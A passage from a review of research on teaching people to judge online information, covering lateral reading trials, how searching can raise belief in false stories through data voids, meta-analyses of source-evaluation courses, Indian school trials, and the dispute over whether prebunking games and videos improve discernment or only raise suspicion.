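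Students in the trained classes improved significantly more than those in the control classes. Andrews reports that the trained students' scores doubled but reached only half of the possible points, so they had started at about a quarter. The doubling compares these students only with their own earlier results, so it isn't an effect size, which would also have to account for any improvement in the control classes.

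The test only partly distinguishes better judgement from more doubt. In one task, students had to explain why an article about technology for small businesses, written by the head of eBay, might not be trustworthy. Other tasks asked about a photo from an unknown user, said to show the effects of the Syrian civil war, and about a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. Doubt was the right response to all of these, so a student who had become suspicious of everything would have had an advantage, although graders also looked for good reasons.

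In two other tasks, students compared a good source with a bad one. One task paired an official chart on student debt with an unattributed graphic, and the other paired a well-sourced Wikipedia entry with a student essay on a college website. General suspicion doesn't help students choose between the two. A single total score combines both kinds of task, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

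### The college nutrition course

Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, taught the same ideas in an online nutrition course at a large American state university in summer 2020. Students worked through four modules of about an hour each, one a week. They watched videos, judged web pages about nutrition and then watched a researcher judge the same pages. The 87 students who completed everything also took a test before and after the modules, with questions about social and political websites.

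Average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. Judging by the published standard errors, this is a gain of roughly 1.3 standard deviations, which would be very large for an educational trial. But the trial had no control group, so the gain includes the effect of anything else that changed over those weeks, such as familiarity with the test. Taking the tests was voluntary, and the result doesn't cover students who dropped out along the way. The two versions of the test also seem to have differed in difficulty, since one section of the course gained 4.1 points and the other, which took the versions in the opposite order, gained 2.2.

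Students' answers to one question show more clearly what they learned. They had to judge whether a website that rejected the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source on global warming, and were told that they could open a new tab and search. Three of the 87 students did so before the course, and 67 did afterwards. The number who relied on the .org address fell from 23 to seven, on the presence of links from 21 to seven, and on the "About" page from 14 to two. It seems unlikely that practice with the test alone could have changed their habits so much.

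Their conclusions improved less. Only 36 of the 67 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 looked elsewhere and then either decided the site was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

### Canada's CTRL-F curriculum

The largest of the school studies tested CTRL-F, a programme from the Canadian civic education charity CIVIX. It teaches students to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,278 middle and high school students who took the programme.

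CIVIX's *The Evidence* gives the figures people usually quote. Students read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% of the time a week after it. The share of answers that mentioned meaningful background information rose from 9% to 50%. These are before-and-after figures, like those from the nutrition course.

The controlled comparison was much smaller, with 316 of the CTRL-F students and 287 students in control classes matched by teacher. Matching reduces the chance that better teachers explain the result, but it isn't the same as assigning classes at random. Brodsky and colleagues found that the CTRL-F students used lateral reading more than the control students and were more likely to prefer it. Canadian Teacher Magazine's *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation* reports that they were also much more likely to judge correctly how far to trust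 an example and to reason soundly about it.

Before the lessons, many students already said they favoured some lateral reading strategies, but they rarely used them. Afterwards, their stated preferences and their behaviour matched more closely. Only asking students how they would check a website would therefore have overestimated their skills at the start and missed much of what the course changed.

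CIVIX also quotes a student's answers. Before the course, the student was content with the American College of Pediatricians' website because it had contact details and wasn't cluttered with advertisements. After it, the student looked up an anti-vaccine group on Wikipedia and concluded that it was a source of misinformation. The student had learned to look elsewhere, but both groups deserved distrust, so we can't tell from these answers whether the student would also have recognised a good source.

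### Searching more and judging better

Training changes how people search more reliably than it changes how well they judge. The table shows both outcomes for the studies that reported both. It also includes MediaWise for Seniors, an online course for Americans aged 60 and over.

| Course | Looked elsewhere, before and after | Judged well, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition course (climate website) | 3% → 77% | 2% → 41% |
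| CTRL-F | 11% → 59% | 9% → 50% (cited meaningful background) |
| MediaWise for Seniors | 4% → 71% | 64% → 85% (told true headlines from false) |

The columns on the right measure different things, and only the MediaWise figure, from *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022), covers true items as well as false ones. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* reports that 143 people took the course, and that accuracy among 238 people who did not rose only from 55% to 57%. The comparison is encouraging, but the groups were already nine points apart at the start and may have differed in other ways. Course takers' accuracy rose by 21 points, much less than the 67-point rise in searching. Many participants had already judged headlines correctly without any research, so their accuracy had less room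 to improve.

People who search during a test may not search at home, either. The nutrition students knew they were being asked for their opinion of a website, and the directions mentioned opening a new tab. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026) accepts that lateral reading can be effective but objects that it relies on people making the effort when they need it, despite their habits and their attachment to the people they follow online.

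The best test of judgement is a German trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026). It randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults and measured discernment, which most of the classroom studies did not. One group learned source-focused lateral reading, for telling trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned a claim-focused search strategy, for checking whether a statement was credible, and a control group learned neither. The claim-focused strategy is closer to what the reader of a chatbot's answer needs, because learning about the company behind the chatbot won't reveal which sentence is wrong.

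Both groups searched for more information than the control group, but their discernment improved only slightly, and some of the improvements could not be distinguished from zero. Two weeks later, the differences from the control group were no longer detectable. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and the search strategy raised trust in trustworthy ones. Either change would help people tell good sources from bad, and neither matches what a general rise in suspicion would produce.

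Three years earlier, McGrew (2023) reviewed the research and found evidence that lateral reading lessons improve people's evaluations from elementary school to adulthood. The German trial doesn't contradict this, but it suggests caution about the size of the benefit. Students made large gains on a school test after spending hours learning the skills it scored, but in a randomized trial with a representative sample of adults, participants improved much less at telling good information from bad.

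### How searching can backfire

Telling people to search can also make them more likely to believe something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, which reports five experiments with American adults between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read popular news articles, most only a day or two old, and judged whether the main claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before answering. A panel of professional fact checkers rated the same articles.

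In the first and last experiments, separate groups of people judged articles with and without searching. In the other three, the same people judged each article before and after searching.

| Experiment | Change in false stories rated true | Change in true stories rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles, same people twice | +7.1 | +2.1 |
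| 3. Articles from experiment 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Covid-19 articles, same people twice | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, browsing recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching increased belief in false stories in every experiment. The increases for true stories in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false story false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

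In signal detection terms, experiments 1 and 5 look mostly like a change in response criterion. People became readier to accept whatever they had read, true or false, which is the opposite of the general doubt that bad training might cause. In experiments 2 to 4, belief in false stories rose more than belief in true ones, so searching probably made discernment worse. This may be partly because many people already believed the true stories from mainstream outlets, which left less room for an increase. Searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets much more, by 23 points in experiment 5, so it helped people judge those stories.

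Even the professional fact checkers often disagreed about which stories were false, which weakens the evidence. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false stories whose rating didn't depend on one fact checker, the effect was still in the same direction, but in two of the four experiments it was no longer statistically significant on the main measure.

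A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the reverse. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also found the speakers less credible. So searching doesn't always backfire, and the outcome probably depends on what people find.

### Data voids and what training can do about them

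The likely mechanism is a *data void*, a topic or phrase for which a search engine has little reliable information. Reputable outlets often ignore a fabricated story, and fact-checks can take days or weeks to appear, if they appear at all. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy the story from each other. Someone who searches for it may find several pages that seem to confirm it but all go back to the same source.

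In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what people typed into Google and which results they saw. Searches about false stories brought up at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for true stories. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address. For false stories, 77% of these searches brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Leaving the original article out of the results narrowed the gap to 57% against 18%.

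One false story warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid-19 lockdowns and vaccine requirements. Of the searches that used the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets would hardly ever use the full phrase, so searching for it mostly finds pages by people who already accept the story.

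Compared with people who hadn't searched, those who saw a fair number of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false story. Those who saw only very reliable ones were neither more nor less likely to believe it, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes that searching will expose a falsehood. This pattern fits the data-void explanation, but the researchers didn't assign people to see good or bad search results, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

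Aslett and colleagues point out that curricula such as Civic Online Reasoning teach much more than "search for it". Several of the fact checkers' habits would help with data voids. Searching for the organization behind an article keeps the article's loaded phrases out of the query. Adding words such as "funding" or "who is behind" makes the results more likely to include independent reporting. Reading the results page before clicking can help the reader notice when every link comes from an unfamiliar site. The district lessons covered some of this directly, including how website owners use search engine optimization to push poor pages to the top.

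Some evidence suggests that skill makes a difference. In the fifth experiment, people were 3.4 percentage points less likely to paste in a false story's headline or web address for each standard deviation increase in digital literacy. But this is a correlation, and a course might not produce the same change, so Aslett and colleagues call for more testing of lateral reading lessons.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* is more reassuring, since it found no evidence of backfire in either group, including the one that learned to search for claims. Its participants learned a search strategy, whereas most of those in the American experiments were only encouraged to search and given brief instructions. The trials also took place in different countries and several years apart, so the comparison can't show that the teaching prevented the harm.

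## Wider courses in judging sources and news

Lateral reading is one of several ways to teach people to judge a source. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on courses that teach this skill, with 17,120 participants in all. Schools and universities hosted 59 of the experiments. The average effect was g = 0.42, which means about 66% of trained people scored above the untrained average.

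Fendt and colleagues excluded courses that taught people only to check claims, so their result is about judging who wrote something. But people reading a chatbot's answer more often need to know whether a particular sentence is true.

### Four ways to teach it

In *historical thinking* courses, students learn to read as historians do. They ask who wrote a document and why, picture the circumstances in which the author wrote it, and compare it with other documents. *Sourcing* courses focus on the author, date and purpose of any kind of text. *Multiple document literacy* means reading several texts that may conflict and combining them while keeping track of where each claim came from. The fourth approach is *lateral reading*.

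| Approach | Experiments | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 14 | 0.55 |
| Historical thinking | 7 | 0.42 |
| Sourcing | 23 | 0.41 |
| Multiple document literacy | 20 | 0.35 |

Lateral reading did better than the other three approaches taken together, but the evidence for its lead is weak. The p-value was 0.093, which is significant at the 10% threshold Fendt and colleagues chose but not at the usual 5%. The approaches were also tested on different students with different tests, so this is not a direct comparison.

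Results also depended on what the researchers measured. The average effect was 0.52 for knowledge about sources, 0.51 for search habits and 0.42 for reasoning, but only 0.29 for judging how credible a source is. The 0.29 figure is a better guide than 0.42 to whether courses improve people's judgement. The lateral reading trials showed a similar gap between searching and judging.

### What the average means for the next school

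A school that runs a course could get an effect far from the average of 0.42. The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.49, but courses differ a great deal. Fendt and colleagues give a 95% *prediction interval* of −0.33 to 1.17, which is where they would expect the effect in a new, similar study to fall 19 times out of 20. At the top of that range, 88% of the trained students would beat the untrained average, while at the bottom only 37% would, meaning that trained students would do worse on average than untrained ones.

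A bad outcome is possible but unlikely. If effects follow a bell curve, the published variances imply that about 13% of new results would be below zero and another 15% would be between 0 and 0.2.

The interval describes one outcome in one new study, but many experiments measured several outcomes. Some of its width may therefore come from differences between outcomes, such as search habits and credibility judgements, rather than between good and bad courses. The paper doesn't settle how much, because in one place it attributes most of the variation to differences within studies, and in another to differences between studies.

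The school can't narrow the range much by choosing a course with the right features. Fendt and colleagues estimated that 87% of the variation in results reflected real differences rather than chance, and the figure was still 85% after they accounted for every feature that made a significant difference. Teaching with fewer than five students per instructor had an average effect of 0.94, but that average comes from only three results. Courses with no human teacher did about as well as ordinary classes (0.46 and 0.45). The average was 0.31 in the five experiments outside schools and universities, which are the closest to a course for the general public.

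The overall average may also be too high. One standard correction for bias towards small, successful studies lowers it to 0.36. One of Fendt and colleagues' own checks, called a z-curve, also suggests publication bias, although they conclude that it is unlikely. About 51% of the results were statistically significant, but the z-curve estimates that only 16% would be if researchers had reported everything. A gap that large usually means that some disappointing results are missing. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), raises the same possibility about health literacy courses.

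### A few minutes of tips

Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a very brief form of teaching in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. They used Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", a list already shown to users in 14 countries, which included advice to be sceptical of headlines that sound unbelievable. After the 2018 midterm elections, the researchers gave ten of these tips to a random part of a sample of 4,907 Americans. In India, around the 2019 election, they tested six adapted tips on 3,273 people online and 3,744 people face to face.

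Everyone then rated the accuracy of real headlines, some from mainstream news outlets and others from stories that fact-checkers had found to be false. The table gives the online results in signal detection terms, with false headlines as the signal. "Rejected" means people rated a headline as not very accurate or not at all accurate.

| | False headlines rejected | Mainstream headlines rejected | d′ | c |
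|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no tips | 68% | 43% | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| United States, tips | 76% | 45% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| India online, no tips | 51% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| India online, tips | 56% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from rounded group averages. They suggest that the Americans became both more discerning and more suspicious, while the Indians mostly became more suspicious. On the full four-point scale, Guess and colleagues found that the gap between ratings of mainstream and false headlines grew by 26.5% in the United States and about 17% in India, and both increases were statistically significant. They also found that the Americans lowered their ratings most for headlines that people without the tips already found implausible, while the Indians seem to have lowered theirs for headlines in general.

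More suspicion could easily do harm, since most of the news people read comes from mainstream outlets. Guess and colleagues used the browsing records of some of their American participants to estimate that people who had seen the tips would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they normally come across, compared with 62.9% without them. So the tips would probably do slightly more good than harm. But the result may depend on the subject. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) reports that American adults became more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

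The tips had no detectable effect in the face-to-face survey, which took place in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh. Interviewers read the headlines aloud. Only 6% of these participants had a degree, compared with 76% of the online group, and 11% used WhatsApp, compared with 90%. But the difference in discernment gains between the two Indian groups was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that tips work only for educated people who spend a lot of time online.

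### One hour and six hours in Bihar

An hour of face-to-face training, far more than a page of tips, did not detectably improve people's ability to identify misinformation on average. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) tested this training with 1,224 people in Bihar, India's poorest state, during the 2019 election. It covered two tools for verifying information, with demonstrations.

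Badrinathan then joined a much larger trial in the same state, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages. Families signed up for a free government course without knowing its subject, and the researchers then randomly chose which villages would get lessons on misinformation. Students in the other villages got conversational English lessons, so both groups had a similar amount of teaching and attention.

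The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students learned what misinformation is and the damage it does, how their own biases and those of the media work, and how to check a source or a claim. In the last session they acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a false story. Most of the examples were about health.

In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked the students to rate eight health statements, four true and four false. Students in the villages with the misinformation course were better at telling true from false, by 0.32 standard deviations. That figure includes students who had skipped the lessons. Belief fell for all four false statements, from 0.18 standard deviations for the claim that mobile phone towers cause cancer to 0.44 for the claim that cow urine cures Covid-19. The students also made better choices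 about which statements to share and which sources to trust, with an improvement of 0.21 standard deviations on each.

Belief in the true statements also fell slightly. Amar and colleagues think this is a reasonable trade-off in a country where well-known news outlets have broadcast video game footage as real combat. They may be right, but their argument is for shifting the response criterion toward disbelief, and rejecting more true statements is still a drawback.

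The course had less effect on what students did. Overall, they were no more likely to choose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine or to volunteer to correct rumours in their community, although boys showed some change.

### Why the longer course may have worked

The obvious explanation is that six hours of teaching works better than one. Amar and colleagues make a similar argument, that people need repeated lessons over time. They list six earlier media literacy trials, which lasted from about a minute (reading one tweet) to an hour.

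The 64 experiments give only weak support to the idea that longer courses work better. Their courses ranged from five minutes to 90 hours, and the number of minutes did not predict the effect. Fendt and colleagues found a weak relationship when they used the logarithm of the length, which counts going from one hour to two as much as going from ten to twenty. Six times as much teaching would add less than 0.1 to the expected effect, which isn't enough to explain the difference between the two Bihar trials. Extra time seemed to help lateral reading courses more, by roughly 0.10 for every 100 minutes, whereas longer sourcing courses did worse. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something else about the longer courses may be responsible.

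The teachers may also have affected the result. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, picked 50 teachers for the misinformation course from 400 applicants. They included journalists, professors and fact-checkers. A different recruiter found the English teachers. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that their result reflects both the lessons and the teachers' different backgrounds.

The state agency behind the course offered students a certificate as motivation, and its staff kept reminding families about upcoming classes. Students attended about three of the four sessions on average, in a state where many pupils miss ordinary school. The English students were working towards a certificate too, so motivation can't explain why the misinformation students did better than them. But it may well explain why the course had a chance to work at all, and a government that copied only the lesson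 plans might get worse results.

People may also lack the motivation to use skills they already have. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news when asked to judge it (d = 1.12). This d measures the difference between ratings of true and false news, not the effect of training. The paper suggests that changing incentives may help more than teaching people to spot false news. If so, a short list of tips might work mainly by reminding people to be careful.

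That argument is less convincing for chatbots. The false news in these studies was the kind that fact-checkers debunk, and much of it was probably implausible. People who rated chatbot answers in a study by Nahar and colleagues still missed most of the subtle errors, even though being asked to rate the answers should have prompted them to be careful.

Politics could also explain why the two Bihar trials had different results. Badrinathan's took place during an election, and Amar and colleagues cite it as evidence that motivated reasoning, in which people defend claims that suit their side, can hinder corrections. The school course covered only health, but health was also political, since a member of parliament had held a public event to promote cow urine as a Covid-19 cure. Guess and colleagues also found no consistent sign that their tips worked better or worse on headlines that suited a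 person's party.

The two trials differ in too many ways to say which one explains their different results. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Badrinathan's next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools. We should learn more from that than from another comparison between a course and no course.

### Students who finish the exercise

Some courses look much more effective if researchers count only the people who did the work. In *Fighting "bad science" in the information age*, Tseng, Bonilla and MacPherson (2021) report a trial with 1,081 students at seven Californian high schools. The students read an online article with bad arguments against a vaccine. A week later, half reread it with a worksheet that asked what the evidence was, what was missing and how the author might be wrong. The rest wrote a summary for a friend. Everyone then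 read a second flawed article and rated how trustworthy it was.

The students with the worksheet were 0.118 standard deviations more critical, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Tseng and colleagues estimated the effect on those who complied, it was larger, at 0.316, and statistically significant.

The trial of tips shows how such an estimate normally works. Only 66% of the Americans assigned to read the tips could answer questions about them afterwards. The whole group's average rating of false headlines fell by 0.196 points. If the people who failed the quiz got nothing from the tips, the whole fall came from the other 66%, whose ratings fell on average by 0.196 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.30 points.

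The larger figure measures how much the tips help readers who take them in. But a school or government that offers a course will get the smaller effect, because it can't limit the course to people who will pay attention. Even if it could make everyone pay attention, it couldn't count on getting 0.30. The people who passed the quiz were older, better educated and more interested in politics, and the rest might not benefit as much.

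Another problem with the worksheet trial's figure of 0.316 is that the same calculation gives only about half as much. About 75% of the worksheet group finished at least the beginning of the activity, and 0.118 ÷ 0.75 is about 0.16. Dividing also increases the margin of error in the same proportion, so it can't make an uncertain effect clear. Tseng and colleagues got a different answer because they based their estimate on who had finished the beginning of the activity, whereas the usual method relies on the random assignment. Students who finish their work are probably more careful readers already, and the estimate may partly reflect that difference rather than the worksheet's effect.

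The worksheet group also had a higher dropout rate than the others (30.0% compared with 20.8%), probably because the worksheet was longer and harder. If the least careful readers gave up, the worksheet group would have looked more critical even if the exercise had taught them nothing.

### Who writes the test

Tseng and colleagues wrote both the worksheet and the test. This is common, and it can inflate a course's measured effect because the test writers know exactly what the students have practised. The meta-analysis found larger effects for knowledge about sources and search habits, which fits this explanation, since courses teach those most directly. But Fendt and colleagues did not examine whether effects were larger when a course's designers had written the test, so their data don't show how much this matters. The worksheet trial also shows that a test written by the course's designers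 doesn't guarantee a large effect.

Guess and colleagues used published headlines and the judgements of outside fact-checkers, so they had less room to favour their own lesson. The lesson had modest effects on ratings of false headlines, with a d of 0.20 in the United States and 0.11 in India. Amar and colleagues compare their own d of 0.32 with the Indian figure and conclude that their course did much better. It probably did, but their figure measures the effect on telling true from false, while the Indian figure covers false headlines alone, and the two trials used very different tests.

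Amar and colleagues chose their eight statements from common local health beliefs. The course had covered two of them, and students could have done better on those just by remembering the lesson. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded those two, so memory doesn't explain all of it. The other six were still health claims, like most of the examples in the lessons.

A bigger weakness is how easy the true statements were. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites experiments in which suspicious people got better at spotting false messages but worse at recognising true ones. A test can detect the second effect only if its true items are open to doubt. The true statements in Bihar were that smoking causes lung cancer, seat belts reduce crash injuries, handwashing prevents infections and the Covid-19 vaccine is effective, and nearly all the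 students believed them with or without the course. A student who had started to doubt anything unfamiliar would probably still have accepted most of these statements but rejected a true, surprising answer from a chatbot.

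## Prebunking and the dispute over what it improves

The courses described so far teach people what to do when they come across a doubtful page or story. Prebunking, which psychologists also call inoculation, tries to prepare them beforehand. It warns people of a false claim or a manipulation technique and shows them a weakened example, so that they will recognise the claim or technique when they meet it later. Its supporters say it helps people tell good information from bad. Critics who reanalysed some of the same experiments concluded that it mostly makes people more suspicious.

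### How an inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it makes antibodies. McGuire argued that people who hear a weak version of an argument, together with its rebuttal, can better resist the full-strength version.

A typical inoculation has a warning, a weakened example and a refutation. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-second video on conspiracy theories with all three. After a definition, an exclamation mark appears with the words "Watch out, you are being targeted right now!" The narrator then gives the weakened example, telling viewers that they are only watching because "they" have traced their online behaviour. The narrator refutes this by explaining how stories like it create the illusion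 of a secret plot, and why frightened or uncertain people are more likely to believe them. According to inoculation theory, the warning makes people want to defend themselves, and the refutation gives them the arguments to do so.

Some inoculations deal with a single claim. A teacher might warn students that they will hear the claim that 5G towers cause Covid-19, and explain why it is false. This only works if the teacher knows the claim in advance. In most recent research, researchers instead teach people about misleading techniques, such as citing fake experts, in the hope that they will spot them in claims they have never seen.

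Games may teach better than videos because players have to use the techniques themselves. But people have to choose to play a game and then finish it, while a video can reach them as an advertisement they can't skip.

### A game and a set of videos

In the best-known game, *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. People have played it more than a million times. A five-minute game about Covid-19, *Go Viral!*, has the backing of the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. There is even a manual, University of Cambridge, BBC Media Action and Jigsaw's *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, for organisations that want to make their own prebunking material. (Jigsaw is part of Google.)

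In a randomized experiment, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) assigned 96 people to play *Bad News* and 102 to play *Tetris*. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of the same 21 Twitter posts on a seven-point scale. The researchers had written 18 false posts, three for each technique, and taken three true ones from the news. Ratings of the false posts fell further among the *Bad News* players, and the researchers concluded that the game had made them better at spotting misinformation. They did not mention the three true posts in their paper.

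Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested five short inoculation videos on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 people, participants rated a mixture of manipulative and neutral posts, and those who had watched an inoculation video were better at telling the two apart. The researchers also ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and surveyed 22,632 users. People who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to name the technique in a manipulative headline. Komissarov (2026) reports in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that the campaign reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view.

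That is a small gain at a very low price. But the YouTube survey included only manipulative headlines, so it can't show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in ordinary news.

### The first reanalysis

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzes the data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, including the one that left out its true posts.

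Their measure of discrimination uses the whole rating scale. They first counted only a 7 as "true" and calculated the shares of true and false posts that each person had accepted. Then they counted 6 and 7 as "true", and so on down the scale. These pairs of shares form a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d′, AUC does not assume two bell curves of equal width.

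For response bias they used a figure called B″D, which runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything:

B″D = [(1 − T)(1 − F) − TF] ÷ [(1 − T)(1 − F) + TF]

T is the share of true posts the person accepts and F is the share of false ones. A rise in this figure is not bad in itself. It would rise from −0.60 to −0.26 in the imaginary North class, which learned to reject more false answers but no more true ones, and to 0.18 in the South class, which started at the same value and just became more suspicious. Readers can tell which class learned something only from the discrimination figure.

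| Group | People | Discrimination (AUC), before → after | Bias (B″D), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 survey of players | 13,564 | .88 → .91 | −.09 → .04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment with *Tetris* | 96 | .73 → .75 | .07 → .24 |
| *Tetris*, same experiment | 102 | .70 → .71 | .03 → .07 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 survey, first set of posts | 480 | .75 → .78 | .21 → .36 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 survey, second set of posts | the same 480 | .83 → .84 | .14 → .17 |
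| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | 58 | .88 → .88 | −.16 → .14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | 54 | .74 → .77 | .05 → .20 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 survey of players | 1,771 | .89 → .90 | .03 → .13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 experiment | 151 | .86 → .89 | .05 → .21 |
| *Tetris*, same experiment | 235 | .84 → .86 | .08 → .11 |

The games made people more suspicious in every comparison except the one with the second set of posts. Discrimination hardly changed. In the experiment by Basol and colleagues, the increase from .73 to .75 equals a rise in d′ of about 0.1, compared with 0.53 for the North class. This increase could easily be due to chance. The gain in the *Go Viral!* experiment was statistically significant, but it appeared only in a test a week later, which used different posts, and the *Tetris* players improved on it too.

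The 2019 survey is an exception, with a small but clear gain in discrimination, and it supplied 13,564 of the roughly 17,400 people in the reanalysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount this result because the survey's two true posts were too easy to recognize as true. One said that President Trump wanted to build a wall between the United States and Mexico, and the other said that Brexit would officially happen in 2019. Players rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and the game was unlikely to make people doubt them. General suspicion could therefore lower only the ratings of the false posts, which would look like better discrimination.

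The true posts in the experiment by Basol and colleagues were about as obscure as the false ones. One true post reported that overnight ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low, and one false post claimed that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. People gave the true posts the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 survey. After playing *Bad News*, they rated both true and false posts lower.

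This is a good reason not to rely on the 2019 survey, but it doesn't prove that the games have no effect on discrimination. No group that played a game got worse, and most improved by .01 to .03, while changes in the comparison groups ranged from −.01 to .02. The groups in the randomized experiments were small, and some tests had only three true posts, so these studies would probably have missed a slight improvement.

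### Larger analyses with opposite answers

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues. They collected their own data and also found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

Supporters of inoculation replied in October 2025. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall.

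A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with a reported 30,530 people. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments by linking experiments that share a comparison group. It found that inoculation and media literacy lessons did not improve people's ability to tell true from false but made them more willing to call things false.

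The preprint has far less evidence on inoculation than the other analysis, though the two look about the same size. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, the figure of 30,530 counts data points from several rounds of testing, so some people probably appear more than once. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received an inoculation. Most of the others were in control groups or got media literacy lessons, reminders to think about accuracy, or payment.

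For those 729, the estimated change in d′ was 0.002, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −0.13 to 0.14. This interval rules out a gain as large as the North class's, but not a gain of 0.1. The criterion moved towards suspicion by 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. Payment for accuracy raised d′ by 0.20 with almost no change in the criterion.

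Simchon and colleagues have far more data on inoculation, but Stafford notes that it all comes from the research group's own experiments. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the paper, also helped run several of the trials discussed here. Stafford praises the open data and preregistration. But the 33 experiments might share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, and together they would then be little stronger evidence than a single experiment.

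The statistical models may explain part of the disagreement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested each experiment separately, whereas Simchon and colleagues estimated the effects in a single hierarchical model, which can detect a small gain that looks like chance in any one experiment. The network analysis had to turn ratings into yes-or-no answers. On scales with an odd number of points, it treated the middle rating as missing and excluded people with missing values, and it lost 28% of its participants overall. A check that used only even-numbered scales included no inoculated people, so this problem probably affected all 729 of them. People who pick the middle rating are often unsure, and training could well affect them differently.

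The finding of no change in bias is also a little surprising. If d′ rises while the criterion measure c stays the same, people must be accepting more of the reliable news and less of the unreliable news. In the five papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, people who had played a game accepted about as much true news as before, or less. The larger analysis could have missed a small shift towards suspicion, or the videos may work differently from the games.

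But the choice of test items probably matters more than the statistics. In most of the game studies, the researchers wrote the false posts to contain the techniques that the game had taught. People who have learned the techniques should do better on such a test. Spotting them is a real skill, but it will help less with a false post that doesn't use them. Another meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but it measured how credible people found misleading content and how likely they were to share it, not whether they also lost faith in accurate content.

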